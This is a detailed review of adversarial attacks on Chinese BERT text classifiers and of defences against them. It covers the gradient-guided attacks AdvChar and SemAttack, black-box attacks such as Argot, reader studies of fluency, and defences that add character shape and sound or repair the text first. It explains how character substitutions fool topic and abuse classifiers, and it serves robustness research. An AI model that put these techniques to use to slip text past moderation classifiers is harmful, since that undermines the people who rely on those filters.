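Wang and Li attacked two BERT classifiers. The first sorted Chinese news titles into 14 categories with 91.8% accuracy on a test set of 1,000. The second sorted accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, into 11 kinds of financial business with 88.6% accuracy, using account descriptions averaging 94 characters. The WeChat data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat that half of the experiment.

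| Texts and attack | c and κ | Success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles, untargeted | 5, 5 | 100% | 1.58 |
| News titles, untargeted | 10, 10 | 100% | 1.72 |
| News titles, targeted | 5, 5 | 94.1% | 2.92 |
| News titles, targeted | 10, 10 | 94.5% | 3.05 |
| WeChat, untargeted | 5, 5 | 100% | 2.57 |
| WeChat, untargeted | 10, 10 | 100% | 4.28 |
| WeChat, targeted | 5, 5 | 100% | 6.36 |
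| WeChat, targeted | 10, 10 | 99.9% | 12.58 |

The untargeted attack reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to zero, and on WeChat descriptions it changed less than 3% of the characters. Argot, a black-box attack, had to change 37% of the characters in product reviews to fool BERT 81% of the time.

That contrast overstates the value of gradients. Argot makes only changes that a reader should be able to undo, whereas AdvChar may use any character that the optimisation finds. The tasks also differ. A sentiment classifier has two opposite labels, but when there are 11 or 14 labels, the correct one is usually similar to another that the classifier could plausibly choose, as with accounts that offer funds and accounts that offer other financial products.

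The targeted figures are also for a favourable case, because Wang and Li tried several targets and report the one that worked best, which was "entertainment news" for the titles. When they instead aimed each title at the next category in numerical order, success fell from 94.5% to 90.3% and the average number of changes rose from 3.0 to 4.5.

They conclude that raising c and κ improves the success rate but also increases the number of changes. The table clearly shows the increase in changes but barely any improvement in the success rate. In the targeted WeChat attack, doubling both constants doubled the number of changes without improving the success rate.

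### Random swaps as a baseline

Wang and Li also made random swaps to show that the choice of characters matters. They sorted the character embeddings into 1,000 clusters, picked two characters in each title (three in each WeChat description), and replaced each with a random character from a different cluster. This fooled the classifier on 4.0% of the titles and 0.6% of the descriptions.

The success rates must cover only the titles that the news classifier had labelled correctly before the swaps. The classifier mislabelled 8.2% of the unaltered titles, and if those errors had counted as successes, the rate for random swaps would hardly have been as low as 4.0%.

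The random baseline is weak, because it apparently had a single try per text, while AdvChar ran the classifier up to 100 times. If every random try had an independent 4% chance, 100 tries would succeed on 98% of the titles. The true figure would be lower, because some titles are much harder to flip than others and repeated tries on those would keep failing. Even so, a random attack with the same number of tries might have come close to AdvChar on the news titles. On WeChat the same calculation gives only 45%, so the case for gradients is stronger with longer texts.

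### Telltale characters

Wang and Li were surprised that BERT failed so easily, and they looked at individual cases. In a crime headline, AdvChar changed 女老板 ("female owner") to 庾老板 ("owner Yu"), which changed the label from society news to entertainment news. 庾 is an uncommon surname that belongs to a celebrity, and in the training set it occurred only in entertainment news.

A similar case involved 网富宝 (Wangfubao), a WeChat account described as an online platform for simulating and analysing fund investments. When AdvChar changed the first occurrence of the name to 网富气, the classifier moved the account from "funds" to "other financial management", even though the rest of the description, including the word 基金 ("fund"), was unchanged. Wang and Li point out that 气 ("gas") often appears in the descriptions of accounts that deal in oil and gas products.

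They conjecture that BERT classifiers rely on a limited set of telltale characters, which they call statistical cues, and do not understand the sentence. Longer texts contain more cues, which would explain why the WeChat descriptions needed more changes than the titles.

Some of their other examples fit this well. When 15比7 ("15 to 7") in a basketball headline became 1568 7, the label changed from sports to lottery, where long runs of digits are expected. When 债市 ("bond market") became 港市 ("Hong Kong market"), the label changed from finance to stocks.

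At least one example does not fit. A headline about a teacher (教师) who asked weak students for an enrolment deposit had the label "society". AdvChar replaced 教 with 蔚, a character used mainly in names, and the label became "education". But 教 is the first character of 教育 ("education") and ought to be one of the strongest cues for that category, so removing it should have made the education label less likely. How the classifier used 教 evidently depended on the characters around it.

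A simple, direct test of the conjecture would be to insert 庾 into several hundred unrelated headlines and count how many the model reclassifies as entertainment news. Wang and Li report no such test, so the conjecture rests on a handful of cases they picked out after the fact. It is still a reasonable explanation for many of those cases.

### Near in embedding space, unlike on the page

AdvChar could pair 女 with 庾 because BERT's embeddings take no account of shape. The two characters look nothing alike. 女 is one of the simplest characters in common use, and 庾 is dense, with a component covering its top and left side. They are not homophones either.

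Wang and Li's description of the replacements as close in meaning to the originals is also doubtful. "Female" and a surname have little in common, and neither do 比 and the number 68. The snapping step picks the character nearest to the shifted vector, and after a large shift that character may not be one of the original's neighbours. Liu, Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier English attack that shifted word vectors and took the nearest word, which could differ greatly in meaning from the original.

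Readers can easily undo the substitution of 狠 for 很, but these swaps are harder to reverse. A reader who sees 庾老板 would not guess that it had been 女老板, because it reads as an owner surnamed Yu. The topic seldom depends on one character, so readers can still identify it in most cases, but they lose part of the content. Changing "bond market" to "Hong Kong market" comes close to changing the topic, because a reader might reasonably think the new headline is about stocks.

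AdvChar also breaks up words. 快乐星球 ("Happy Planet"), the title of a children's series, became 末乐星球, and 教授 ("professor") became 美授. Neither 末乐 nor 美授 is a word. The objection to partial substitutions in the 2023 claim therefore applies to AdvChar. The claim's other objection, that the attacks extend poorly to other languages, applies less well, because the algorithm needs an embedding table and a gradient, and neither is specific to Chinese.

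### Transfer between BERT classifiers

Wang and Li also gave AdvChar's altered texts to other BERT classifiers with different parameters. On the news titles, accuracy fell to 56.9% with the untargeted texts and 49.1% with the targeted ones. On the WeChat descriptions, it fell from 88.2% to 55.2% with the untargeted texts and 14.3% with the targeted ones.

This is much stronger transfer than with ISSC, where BERT still correctly classified four out of five reviews altered to fool DistilBERT. But the conditions were easier, because Wang and Li moved texts between two BERT classifiers of the same design, trained for the same task. If such classifiers learn to rely on the same characters from similar training examples, a text that exploits those characters to fool one will often fool the other. The experiment doesn't show how well AdvChar's texts would work against a different kind of model.

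The targeted WeChat texts contained between 6.4 and 12.6 altered characters on average, depending on c and κ, compared with 2.6 to 4.3 in the untargeted ones. The extra alterations probably account for some of the difference in accuracy. The 14.3% accuracy also measures only how often the second classifier was right, not how often it chose the label the attacker had aimed for.

### SemAttack: the same search with fewer choices

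Two years later, a team that included two of AdvChar's creators published *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022). SemAttack uses the same loss with the same c and κ but restricts the replacements. In the snapping step, it takes the nearest character from a candidate set drawn up for the character being replaced. AdvChar is in effect the special case in which every character is a candidate.

SemAttack builds the candidate set from three sources, which it can use separately or together:

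- **Typos.** Look-alikes come from an open list that covers more than 9,000 characters, and up to five homophones come from a pinyin dictionary. For 美 ("beautiful", also short for "America"), this gives characters such as 养 ("support"), which has a similar shape, and 镁 ("magnesium"), which has the same sound.
- **Synonyms.** These come from the Chinese version of WordNet, a database of words grouped by meaning. It has so few entries for single characters that most of them get no alternative at all.
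- **Contextual neighbours.** These are characters that BERT represents similarly in similar sentences.

The contextual neighbours are the new part of SemAttack. BERT's embedding table has one entry per character, but its layers output vectors that depend on the rest of the sentence. Wang, Xu and colleagues took 5,178 Chinese tokens, collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each, and stored the resulting 508,619 vectors. To find candidates for a character in a new sentence, SemAttack computes its vector there, retrieves the 700 nearest stored vectors, and keeps the characters that occur more than five times among them.

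This separates a character's different meanings. In 美国 ("America"), the neighbours of 美 include 英, 德 and 日, which stand for Britain, Germany and Japan. In 凄美 ("poignant"), they include 惨 and 悲, which both relate to sorrow.

The method can also produce real words where a character-level attack would normally break them. In a headline about forecasts of economic 增长 ("growth"), the candidates for 长 include 速 and 加, which would give 增速 ("growth rate") and 增加 ("increase"), both real words that suit the sentence. The method doesn't guarantee this, but the example shows that an attack can work on single characters without always producing partial substitutions.

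A character swap may produce a fluent but false sentence. Replacing 美 with 英 turns a headline about an American visa officer into one about a British visa officer. The topic is the same and the grammar is correct, so the new headline would count as an adversarial example for a topic classifier, but it would misinform readers without any sign of an error.

Wang, Xu and colleagues open their paper with an example of a homophone swap. Replacing 什 with 甚 in the headline 拿什么能吸引你：我们的海外学子？ ("What can attract you, our overseas students?") changes its predicted category from education to entertainment news. The swap is very mild, since 甚么 is an older way of writing 什么 ("what").

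### SemAttack's results on Chinese

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested SemAttack on the same two collections of text. Their comparison was HotFlip, the gradient method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, which they chose because it needs no dictionaries. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of characters changed:

| Candidates | News, untargeted | News, targeted | WeChat, untargeted | WeChat, targeted |
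|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 81.4%, 21.7% | 40.4%, 27.9% | 95.2%, 11.4% | 0%, none |
| Typos | 96.6%, 20.1% | 81.7%, 34.7% | 86.0%, 7.2% | 88.3%, 12.4% |
| Synonyms | 15.6%, 16.1% | 3.6%, 17.4% | 32.8%, 5.2% | 24.5%, 7.6% |
| Contextual neighbours | 95.0%, 17.4% | 78.3%, 29.4% | 96.8%, 5.8% | 96.4%, 9.4% |
| All three | 99.0%, 15.1% | 92.1%, 26.3% | 98.7%, 4.6% | 98.0%, 8.7% |

With all three sources, SemAttack changed about two characters in a news title, compared with AdvChar's 1.58. Limiting the replacements to plausible ones therefore required only slightly more changes. HotFlip did worse on every test even though it had more characters to choose from, so SemAttack's advantage over it must come from its search method.

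The attack can work without look-alikes. Contextual neighbours, which are chosen without regard to shape, did about as well alone as typos on the news titles and clearly better on WeChat. This matters for other scripts because contextual neighbours require only a BERT-style model and some text in the language. Wang, Xu and colleagues' published code computes the three candidate sets in separate programs before the attack begins, so a user could replace one set without changing the search. The results do not show how effective look-alikes are on their own, because the typo set combines them with homophones.

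As with AdvChar, the targeted figures are for "technology news" and "bank", which Wang, Xu and colleagues chose as targets because they gave the highest rates. They also compared the 14 news categories. Technology and entertainment were the easiest targets, and lottery news was the hardest. Titles were easiest to move out of the horoscope category and hardest to move out of sports. The telltale-character conjecture would roughly predict the difficulty with sports news if sports headlines each contain several strong cues, such as team names and scores, so that losing one makes little difference.

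For black-box tests, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a substitute classifier to reproduce the target's confidence scores, then altered the texts using that substitute. SemAttack succeeded against the target on 58.6% of the news titles and 54.5% of the WeChat descriptions, compared with 44.3% and 21.7% for HotFlip. These are good rates for an attack that never adjusted its texts to the target itself, but they are well below what Argot and ISSC achieve against BERT when they can query the target directly.

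Gradients save effort because each round adjusts every position at once. SemAttack needs fewer than 100 rounds per text, less than half of Argot's average number of queries and a small fraction of ISSC's, though each round takes more computation than a query because it includes a backward pass. In tests on English reviews, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that κ hardly affects the success rate but strongly affects the number of changes, so they set it to 1 for Chinese, with c at 100. Their finding about κ fits AdvChar's figures better than Wang and Li's own interpretation does.

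An appendix to *SemAttack* reports a test on the news titles with unrestricted candidates, and its figures match AdvChar's exactly. But it gives the classifier's original accuracy as 81.8%, while Wang and Li give 91.8%, and it names technology instead of entertainment as the target. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but the figures evidently come from one experiment, so at least one of the descriptions is wrong. The difference in original accuracy affects the often-quoted fall "from 91.8% to 0%" but not the success rates.

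### Gradients for ranking only

Argot's white-box variant uses only the magnitude of gradients, to rank characters or words, and still finds replacements by trial. It does not use the gradient's direction, which would help to select a replacement. This lets it work with replacements that have no simple counterpart in embedding space, such as splitting a character in two.

On short reviews, gradient ranking gave mixed results. It did better in targeted attacks on long news articles, where Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the average success rate rose from 98.73% to 99.37% and the share of characters changed fell from 12.25% to 7.76%. The gains were largest where the black-box attack had been less effective. In attacks meant to make the character-based CNN classify education articles as sports, success rose from 84.0% to 92.8%, and the share of characters changed fell from 37% to 24%.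 The time required fell from 0.79 to 0.39 seconds per character.

Argot ranks positions by their effect on the original label, even in targeted attacks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried using the target label, but its gradients were often too small to compare. When a classifier is almost certain that an article is about education, its confidence in "sports" is close to zero, and small changes to the text barely affect that confidence. AdvChar and SemAttack avoid this problem because their loss uses raw scores, which do not flatten out in the same way.

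Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the white-box variant of Argot only on CNNs and LSTMs. They tested BERT only in the black-box setting, so no direct comparison exists between Argot's gradient ranking and AdvChar or SemAttack on the same model.

### Gradient attacks since 2025

No new gradient-guided attack on Chinese text seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) shares only its name with the 2020 attack and is a black-box method aimed at systems that explain their predictions.

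*OSCR-Attack*, by Kong, Liu and colleagues, replaces discrete choices, which have no gradient, with two matrices of continuous values. The attack optimises both matrices by gradient descent, then converts the result into characters to insert at several positions at once. Because it inserts characters, it doesn't need look-alikes. For Tibetan, which has its own alphabetic script, *面向分类任务的藏文对抗样本生成* presents a white-box attack with a success rate above 90% on several classifiers.

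Research on Chinese has moved towards models that outsiders can only query. *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* (张, 2025) evaluates ChatGPT using nine mainstream Chinese attacks that rank words by importance, all run as black-box attacks. OpenAI does not publish the parameters of the models behind ChatGPT, so an attacker could use AdvChar or SemAttack against them only through a substitute model.

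## How readable and fluent the altered sentences are

Changing one character of a multi-character word can make a sentence read badly even if its label stays the same. It can also change the meaning of a sentence that still reads well.

### Half-changed words

In 图书馆每天九点钟开门 ("the library opens at nine every day"), the last word, 开门, consists of 开 ("open") and 门 ("door"). An attack that works character by character might replace 门 with 们, which sounds almost the same and contains the same shape. 开们 is not a word, because 们 is a plural ending, as in 我们 ("we"), but a Chinese reader will take it for 开门 with a typing error. An attack that gets its candidates from a language model might instead choose 会, which makes 开会 ("hold a meeting"). The altered sentence is fluent, but it now means that the library holds a meeting at nine every day.

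Word segmentation avoids part of this. A good segmenter divides the sentence into 图书馆, 每天, 九点钟 and 开门, so the attack can look for a substitute for 开门 as a whole, such as 开放 ("be open to the public"). Liu, Cai and Qi adopted this remedy, but it works only if the replacement is also a whole word. Like Argot and ISSC, their attack segments the text with Jieba, but all three still turned 气象台 ("weather station") into a non-word by changing one character inside it.

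A whole-word replacement can also be out of context. Wang, Yang and colleagues give an example in which the attack of Liu, Cai and Qi altered a complaint that a computer was 稍微重了点 ("a little heavy"). The attack replaced 重 ("heavy") with 关心 ("be concerned about"), probably because 重 can also mean "attach importance to". The new phrase makes no sense there, but the classifier labelled the review positive with 83% confidence. In the same review, ISSC changed 原故 ("reason") to 愿故. Segmentation is meant to prevent such partial substitutions, but this one is much easier to undo.

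### Reader studies of Argot, AdvChar and SemAttack

Liu, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 native speakers, aged around 24, to judge 50 texts that Argot had altered. The volunteers saw each text next to its original. They answered whether they could understand the altered text, which label it should have, and how good its meaning was compared with the original, on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper reports that 84% of the volunteers found the texts readable and 91% gave them the original label, and that the average quality score was 4.6. (No whole number of people is 91% of 25, so that figure is probably a share of all the answers.)

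The volunteers could see the originals, so they never had to work out which character was meant. Anyone who has just read 很不错 ("very good") will understand 狠不错, but someone who finds the altered review on a website has no original to compare it with. The study therefore shows that people accept the altered texts as versions of the originals, which is easier than recovering the originals unaided. The paper also does not specify which classifier the texts had fooled. This matters because Argot had to change far more of a text to fool BERT than to fool a CNN or LSTM.

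In the paper that introduced AdvChar, Wang, Pan and colleagues mixed 50 unaltered WeChat account descriptions with 50 that AdvChar had altered, and asked ten Chinese students to choose between two labels for each. The students did not see the original versions of the altered descriptions. They chose correctly 84% of the time for the unaltered descriptions and 80% for the altered ones. They were not required to have expertise in finance, which may explain their mistakes on the unaltered descriptions.

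The two halves of the test differed in difficulty. Wang, Pan and colleagues picked the wrong label at random for unaltered descriptions, but for altered ones they used the classifier's wrong answer, which is often a category close to the correct one. That difference, rather than the altered characters, may explain some of the four-point drop. AdvChar had changed only a few characters in a typical description, which made the test easier because a reader could skip them and still identify the topic. The students did not rate fluency.

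Wang, Xu and colleagues tested both labels and language quality on Chinese news titles. In the label test, 26 native speakers chose between the correct category and the one that SemAttack had aimed for. They were right for 94.0% of the unaltered titles and 93.7% of the altered ones, with 50 titles of each kind. That is impressive, given that targeted SemAttack changes about a quarter of the characters in a title. But the readers had only two categories to choose from, while the classifier had 14, and one or two surviving words are often enough to tell sports from technology. The changes can also remove or distort a title's facts without obscuring its topic.

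Wang, Xu and colleagues tested quality on 100 titles that both SemAttack and HotFlip had altered successfully. Five people rated each altered title from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and grammar. A 4 meant that the rater could mostly understand the sentence despite one or two errors, and a 3 meant that the rater could partly understand it. SemAttack averaged 3.85 and HotFlip 3.77. Individual ratings varied by about a point around these averages, so even with 500 ratings for each attack, a gap of 0.08 could be due to chance. HotFlip's score is surprisingly close, because it could use any character as a replacement and it changed more of the text.

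The raters did not score the original titles, so the study can't show how much either attack reduced fluency. Unaltered text does not necessarily get full marks. In an English study, *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers rated originals and altered texts mixed together. The originals averaged only 4.1 out of 5 in one collection and 4.0 in the other, and the altered texts averaged 3.6 and 3.7. The attack therefore lowered the scores by 0.5 and 0.3 points. Assuming a score of 5 for the originals would have put the drop at 1.4 and 1.3.

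### The experiment of Liu, Cai and Qi

Liu, Cai and Qi compared character swaps and word swaps using the same search for both. Their attack ranks words by the usual black-box method, replacing each in turn with an "unknown" marker.

For each word on the list, the attack keeps the candidate that most reduces confidence in the correct label, and it continues until the predicted label changes. The search is greedy and never revisits a word. It skips common function words. The stricter version also requires a similarity above 0.9 from the multilingual sentence encoder.

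The candidates come from four sources:

- HowNet, a database that describes each word by its basic units of meaning, from which the attack takes the five most similar words
- a masked language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which can predict words of more than one character from the context
- homophones, picked at random from characters with the same pinyin
- look-alikes, picked at random from characters that share a component with the original

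A composite attack uses all four. Liu, Cai and Qi ran each version on 500 shopping reviews, which a BERT model labelled positive or negative, and on 500 news texts, which they gave to a RoBERTa model. The news labels are topics such as sports and finance, so the task is topic classification, although they call it entailment, which normally means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were about 90% accurate before the attacks.

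Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts from each attack on a scale from 1 to 5. "Consistency" is how well the original label still fits, and "fluency" is how well the sentence holds together. The table gives the results for the stricter version:

| Replacements | Reviews: success | Consistency | Fluency | News: success | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 56.49% | 2.94 | 2.69 | 75.00% | 3.10 | 3.07 |
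| Masked model | 48.03% | 3.41 | 3.70 | 75.79% | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Homophones | 49.57% | 4.44 | 4.31 | 86.21% | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Look-alikes | 31.02% | 3.75 | 3.31 | 59.81% | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| All four | 87.50% | 3.13 | 2.94 | 98.02% | 2.97 | 3.43 |

These attacks changed a lot of text, between 28% and 38% of a review and between 37% and 50% of a news item. (The paper does not specify whether it counted words or characters.)

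Removing the similarity requirement raised success rates on the reviews considerably, to 81.20% for HowNet substitutes, 74.14% for homophones and 96.00% for the composite attack. On the news texts, no success rate changed by more than half a percentage point. The encoder apparently rejected almost nothing there, even though the homophone attack had changed half of each text, so a similarity score above 0.9 is a weak guarantee that a text still reads well. The volunteers rated only texts produced with the requirement in place, so the experiment can't show whether it improved fluency on the reviews.

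### Do character swaps harm fluency more?

Character-level attacks did not generally harm fluency more than word-level attacks in these ratings. In TextAttack, an open-source library that includes this attack, the homophone and look-alike replacements are called "character swaps", and the HowNet and masked-model replacements are called "word swaps". On the reviews, homophones scored highest for fluency and HowNet words lowest, with look-alikes in between. On the news texts, the masked model's words scored highest, both kinds of character swap were close behind, and HowNet words were again last. Both kinds of character swap scored higher for consistency than both kinds of word swap on both datasets.

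Liu, Cai and Qi give a convincing explanation for HowNet's poor showing. Most models cope with common synonyms, so the attack tends to succeed only when it uses a distant one that does not fit the sentence. A homophone or look-alike changes how a word is written, but readers can still understand the original word. They also found exceptions among characters with more than one pronunciation. For example, 长 is pronounced zhǎng in 校长 ("headmaster") but cháng when it means "long". An attack that used the wrong pronunciation could replace 校长 with 校常, which neither sounds nor looks like the original.

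A homophone can also introduce a meaning that affects a classifier, even though a reader would probably ignore it. In one news text, replacing a character in the word for "should" introduced a character meaning "win", which is a strong cue for sports.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Thirty texts and four volunteers should give 120 ratings per average, but the averages for news are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each comes from only 30 ratings. If individual ratings varied by about a point, as they did in the SemAttack study, 3.57, 3.73 and 3.90 are practically the same score. But the gap between homophones and HowNet on the reviews, 4.31 against 2.69, is far too large to be due to chance.

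The paper also reports the change in fluency. In most rows this is the score minus 5, so Liu, Cai and Qi seem to have assumed that every original was perfectly fluent. The figures conflict for the composite attack on news, where a score of 3.43 would mean a drop of 1.57 but the paper gives 2.53. If the larger drop is correct, the attack scored 2.47 and produced the least fluent news texts of all. Liu, Cai and Qi write that the composite attack achieved the highest success rate without a significant trade-off in fluency, but this is hard to reconcile with its score of 2.94 on the reviews, well below three of the four separate attacks.

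None of this refutes Liu, Cai and Qi's claim as it applies to AdvChar, the attack they had just discussed when they made it. Unlike their own attack, AdvChar can replace a character without preserving its sound or part of its shape. Nobody has published fluency ratings for AdvChar's sentences. HotFlip, which had similar freedom in choosing characters, scored 3.77 on news titles, so even unrestricted swaps may be less disruptive than the claim suggests, at least where an attack changes only a few characters.

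### Replacing longer pieces

The best evidence for the claim comes from *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2020). A sentence-piece is a string of characters that a program has found to be common in a large body of raw text, without first segmenting the text into words. Li, Shao and colleagues built a vocabulary of about 60,000 pieces. Only 9% are single characters, and 44% have two characters. The rest are longer and include whole phrases such as 这个问题 ("this problem"). The researchers then trained a BERT-style model to predict pieces from their context.

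The attack tries the model's top 12 predictions as replacements for the most important pieces of a text. For 今天 ("today"), these include the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") and the single character 今 ("now"). Since the length can change, the attack can replace a word with a phrase or a phrase with a word, which a character swap cannot do.

Li, Shao and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One replaced single characters with predictions from the ordinary Chinese BERT, and the other segmented the text with Jieba and replaced words with others that had similar embeddings. They attacked BERT classifiers on 200 texts from each of four datasets. Judges rated fluency from 1 to 5:

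| Dataset | Accuracy before | After: characters | After: words | After: pieces | Fluency: characters | Fluency: words | Fluency: pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IflyTek (119 categories) | 60.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Weibo (8 emotions) | 92.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Sogou (12 genres) | 93.5% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 18.5% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Law34 (34 kinds of court decision) | 93.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

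Replacing pieces was the most fluent method on every dataset, but also the least successful. The drop in success was largest on Weibo, where the classifier kept 35% accuracy instead of 27%. Li, Shao and colleagues consider this a good trade because success is worth little if the text no longer reads naturally. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports much the same pattern in English, where altered texts generally became harder to read as attacks grew stronger.

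Character swaps read worse here, as the 2023 claim predicts, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Segmentation contributed little of the improvement, since whole words scored at most 0.1 points higher than single characters. The gaps are small partly because the attacks changed little of the text, and the character version altered between 2.7% and 9.1% of the characters. The character swaps came from a language model and were not chosen for sound or shape, so the comparison does not extend to homophones or look-alikes.

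The judges saw originals mixed with altered texts, which is a better design than Argot's, but the paper does not report how many judges there were or how they scored the originals. The judges agreed that the original label still fitted 90% to 97% of the piece-level texts. However, a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes, and Li, Shao and colleagues count "irrelevant but fluent" substitutes as successes if the label stays the same.

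### Perplexity and BERTScore

Readers are slow and cost money, so many papers measure fluency with a language model instead. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n characters c₁ to cₙ, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(cᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each character after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely characters.

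Perplexity can be lower for a false sentence than for a misspelled one that is still easy to understand. The library sentence, 图书馆每天九点钟开门, has ten characters. Suppose for simplicity that a model gives each of them a probability of 1 in 10, so that the perplexity is 10. If 们 replaces 门 and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 after 开, the perplexity rises to about 25, although any reader can tell what the sentence means. If 会 replaces 门 instead, with a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity stays at 10, but the sentence now means that the library holds a meeting at nine every day.

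The increase in perplexity also depends on the length of the text. In a text of 100 characters, the same typing error would raise perplexity only from 10 to about 11. An error in the middle of a sentence can raise it more than one at the end, because it also makes the characters after it harder to predict.

SemAttack's results for Chinese suggest that perplexity can be a poor guide to how people judge altered text. The perplexity of its altered titles was 317, compared with 488 for HotFlip's, but human raters scored the two attacks only 0.08 points apart. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that typos usually look fine to people but can greatly affect scores from models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

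BERTScore measures similarity to the original text, not fluency. A BERT-style model turns each token in both texts into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so identical texts score 1. It has a similar weakness with look-alike characters if the underlying model ignores their shape, because 门 and 们 are then unrelated tokens. SemAttack scored 0.76 and HotFlip 0.60, again a much wider gap than readers saw.

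The evidence that ISSC produces natural sentences comes entirely from BERTScore and perplexity, because Wang, Yang and colleagues did no reader study. ISSC had the highest average BERTScore of the six attacks they compared. It also had lower perplexity than every other attack except BERT-Attack, a method first developed for English. The researchers point out that BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a masked language model, which favours likely words and so keeps perplexity low. BERT-Attack had the lowest average success rate of the six, at 69.07%.

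In targeted attacks on news texts, for one of the two target categories, ISSC's texts had a BERTScore of 0.88, compared with 0.86 for Argot and 0.85 for Liu, Cai and Qi's attack. Perplexity worsened by 3.57 for ISSC, 8.14 for Argot and 5.68 for Liu, Cai and Qi. ISSC also changed the fewest characters, 23% compared with 29% for Argot and 35% for Liu, Cai and Qi. Unchanged characters match themselves almost perfectly, so an attack that changes fewer characters will tend to score better whatever replacements it uses. The figures support the view that ISSC disturbs a text less overall, but they don't show that a swap chosen by sound and shape looks more natural to a reader than one of Argot's.

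Checking by eye is slower but avoids the problem. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test set of visually altered characters, includes a substitution only if a visual check confirmed that the original was recoverable. Recoverable errors can still disrupt reading, though. *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, an eye-tracking study of look-alikes, homophones and characters with missing strokes, cites earlier evidence that misspelled words interfere with word recognition in normal reading. Someone may understand 开们 correctly and rate the sentence highly, yet take longer to read it. None of the studies of Chinese attacks described here measured reading time.

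## Experiments that give models shape, sound or adversarial training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues say Argot succeeds because the models it attacks have no prior knowledge of character shape or pronunciation. Researchers can test this by giving the models that information and repeating the attack. If the lack of it is the main cause, the success rate should fall substantially.

### Shape and sound in the input

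Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, presented a BERT-style model that starts from three vectors for each character:

- an ordinary character embedding, c
- a glyph embedding, g, computed from images of the character in three fonts, each 24 by 24 pixels
- a pinyin embedding, p, computed from the letters and tone of its pronunciation

For the glyph embedding, the model joins the pixel values of the three images into one long list and passes it through a layer of weights. For the pinyin embedding, a separate program chooses the pronunciation that fits the context, and a small convolutional network then processes the letters two at a time. 长 therefore gets one pinyin vector in 校长 ("headmaster") and another when it means "long". A final layer merges the three vectors. Leaving out a constant term, it computes

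v = W_c c + W_g g + W_p p

where the three W's are tables of weights learned in training. The model adds the position vector to v and continues like BERT.

Suppose an attack replaces 很 with 狠. Both are pronounced hěn, so p stays the same, and the images differ only on the left side. The input changes by

v' − v = W_c (c' − c) + W_g (g' − g)

The second term may be small, but nothing in the design keeps the first one small, and training provides little incentive to shrink it. Sun and colleagues trained the model to predict hidden characters in ordinary web text, where a good model has to distinguish "very" from "ruthless". They aimed for higher accuracy on standard tasks, not resistance to attacks.

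Argot fooled ChineseBERT 76.99% of the time and the base version of BERT 81.47% of the time, and it had to change slightly more of each text to fool ChineseBERT. This small gain in robustness may have little to do with shape or sound, because RoBERTa, which uses neither, did almost as well (78.10%).

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their character-based CNN by adding one kind of feature and attacking with the matching kind of change. Pinyin features cut the average success rate of pinyin-only attacks from 70.1% to 65.4%, and glyph features cut the average for glyph-only attacks from 80.1% to 77.7%. Both features helped, as predicted, but each reduced the success rate by less than a tenth.

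### TextShield, an earlier combination

Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, had already combined shape and sound embeddings with a program that repairs the text first. The program works like a translation system, turning altered Chinese into normal Chinese. They trained it on two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task.

To test the defence, they attacked classifiers that detect abusive posts, using a Chinese version of TextBugger that could make at most four changes. The attacker could query the whole defended system, so the attack adapted to the defence. These are the success rates, with ranges where the researchers tried two ways of merging the embeddings:

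| Defence | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 89.1% |
| Public spelling corrector | 83.0% | 87.2% |
| Shape and sound embeddings | 62.2–68.7% | 55.5–72.6% |
| Trained repair program | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Embeddings and repair program | 21.9–24.0% | 23.8–26.8% |

The embeddings helped much more here than in the Argot tests, perhaps because the attack could make at most four changes. The repair program alone still helped more than the embeddings, but it had been trained on the same kinds of change the attack used, including look-alikes, homophones and inserted symbols. The public corrector, built for ordinary spelling mistakes, barely helped.

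Li, Du and colleagues also collected 2,000 abusive posts that users had disguised by hand. The repair program fixed fewer than 20% of the homophones in them, but the CNN with both defences still labelled over 90% of the posts correctly, compared with less than half for the undefended CNN. The researchers suggest that repairing one or two changes in a post is often enough. An English version of the defence, without the sound embeddings, cut TextBugger's success rate against a CNN from 88.0% to between 26.5% and 28.3%, so the approach does not depend on Chinese characters.

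### RoChBert's graph of similar characters

ChineseBERT has to be trained from scratch. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead adds information about similar characters to an existing BERT model while training it for a particular task.

RoChBert starts with a graph of 7,707 characters, in which a link joins two characters that look or sound alike. Of its 109,706 links, 81,108 mark similar shapes and 32,894 mark similar sounds, with some pairs presumably counted in both groups. An earlier graph used an image network to compare shapes, but it missed pairs such as 微 and 薇. The second character contains the whole of the first, but the component on top pushes it down and changes the image. RoChBert therefore also compares the order of strokes and looks for the longest sequence that two characters share.

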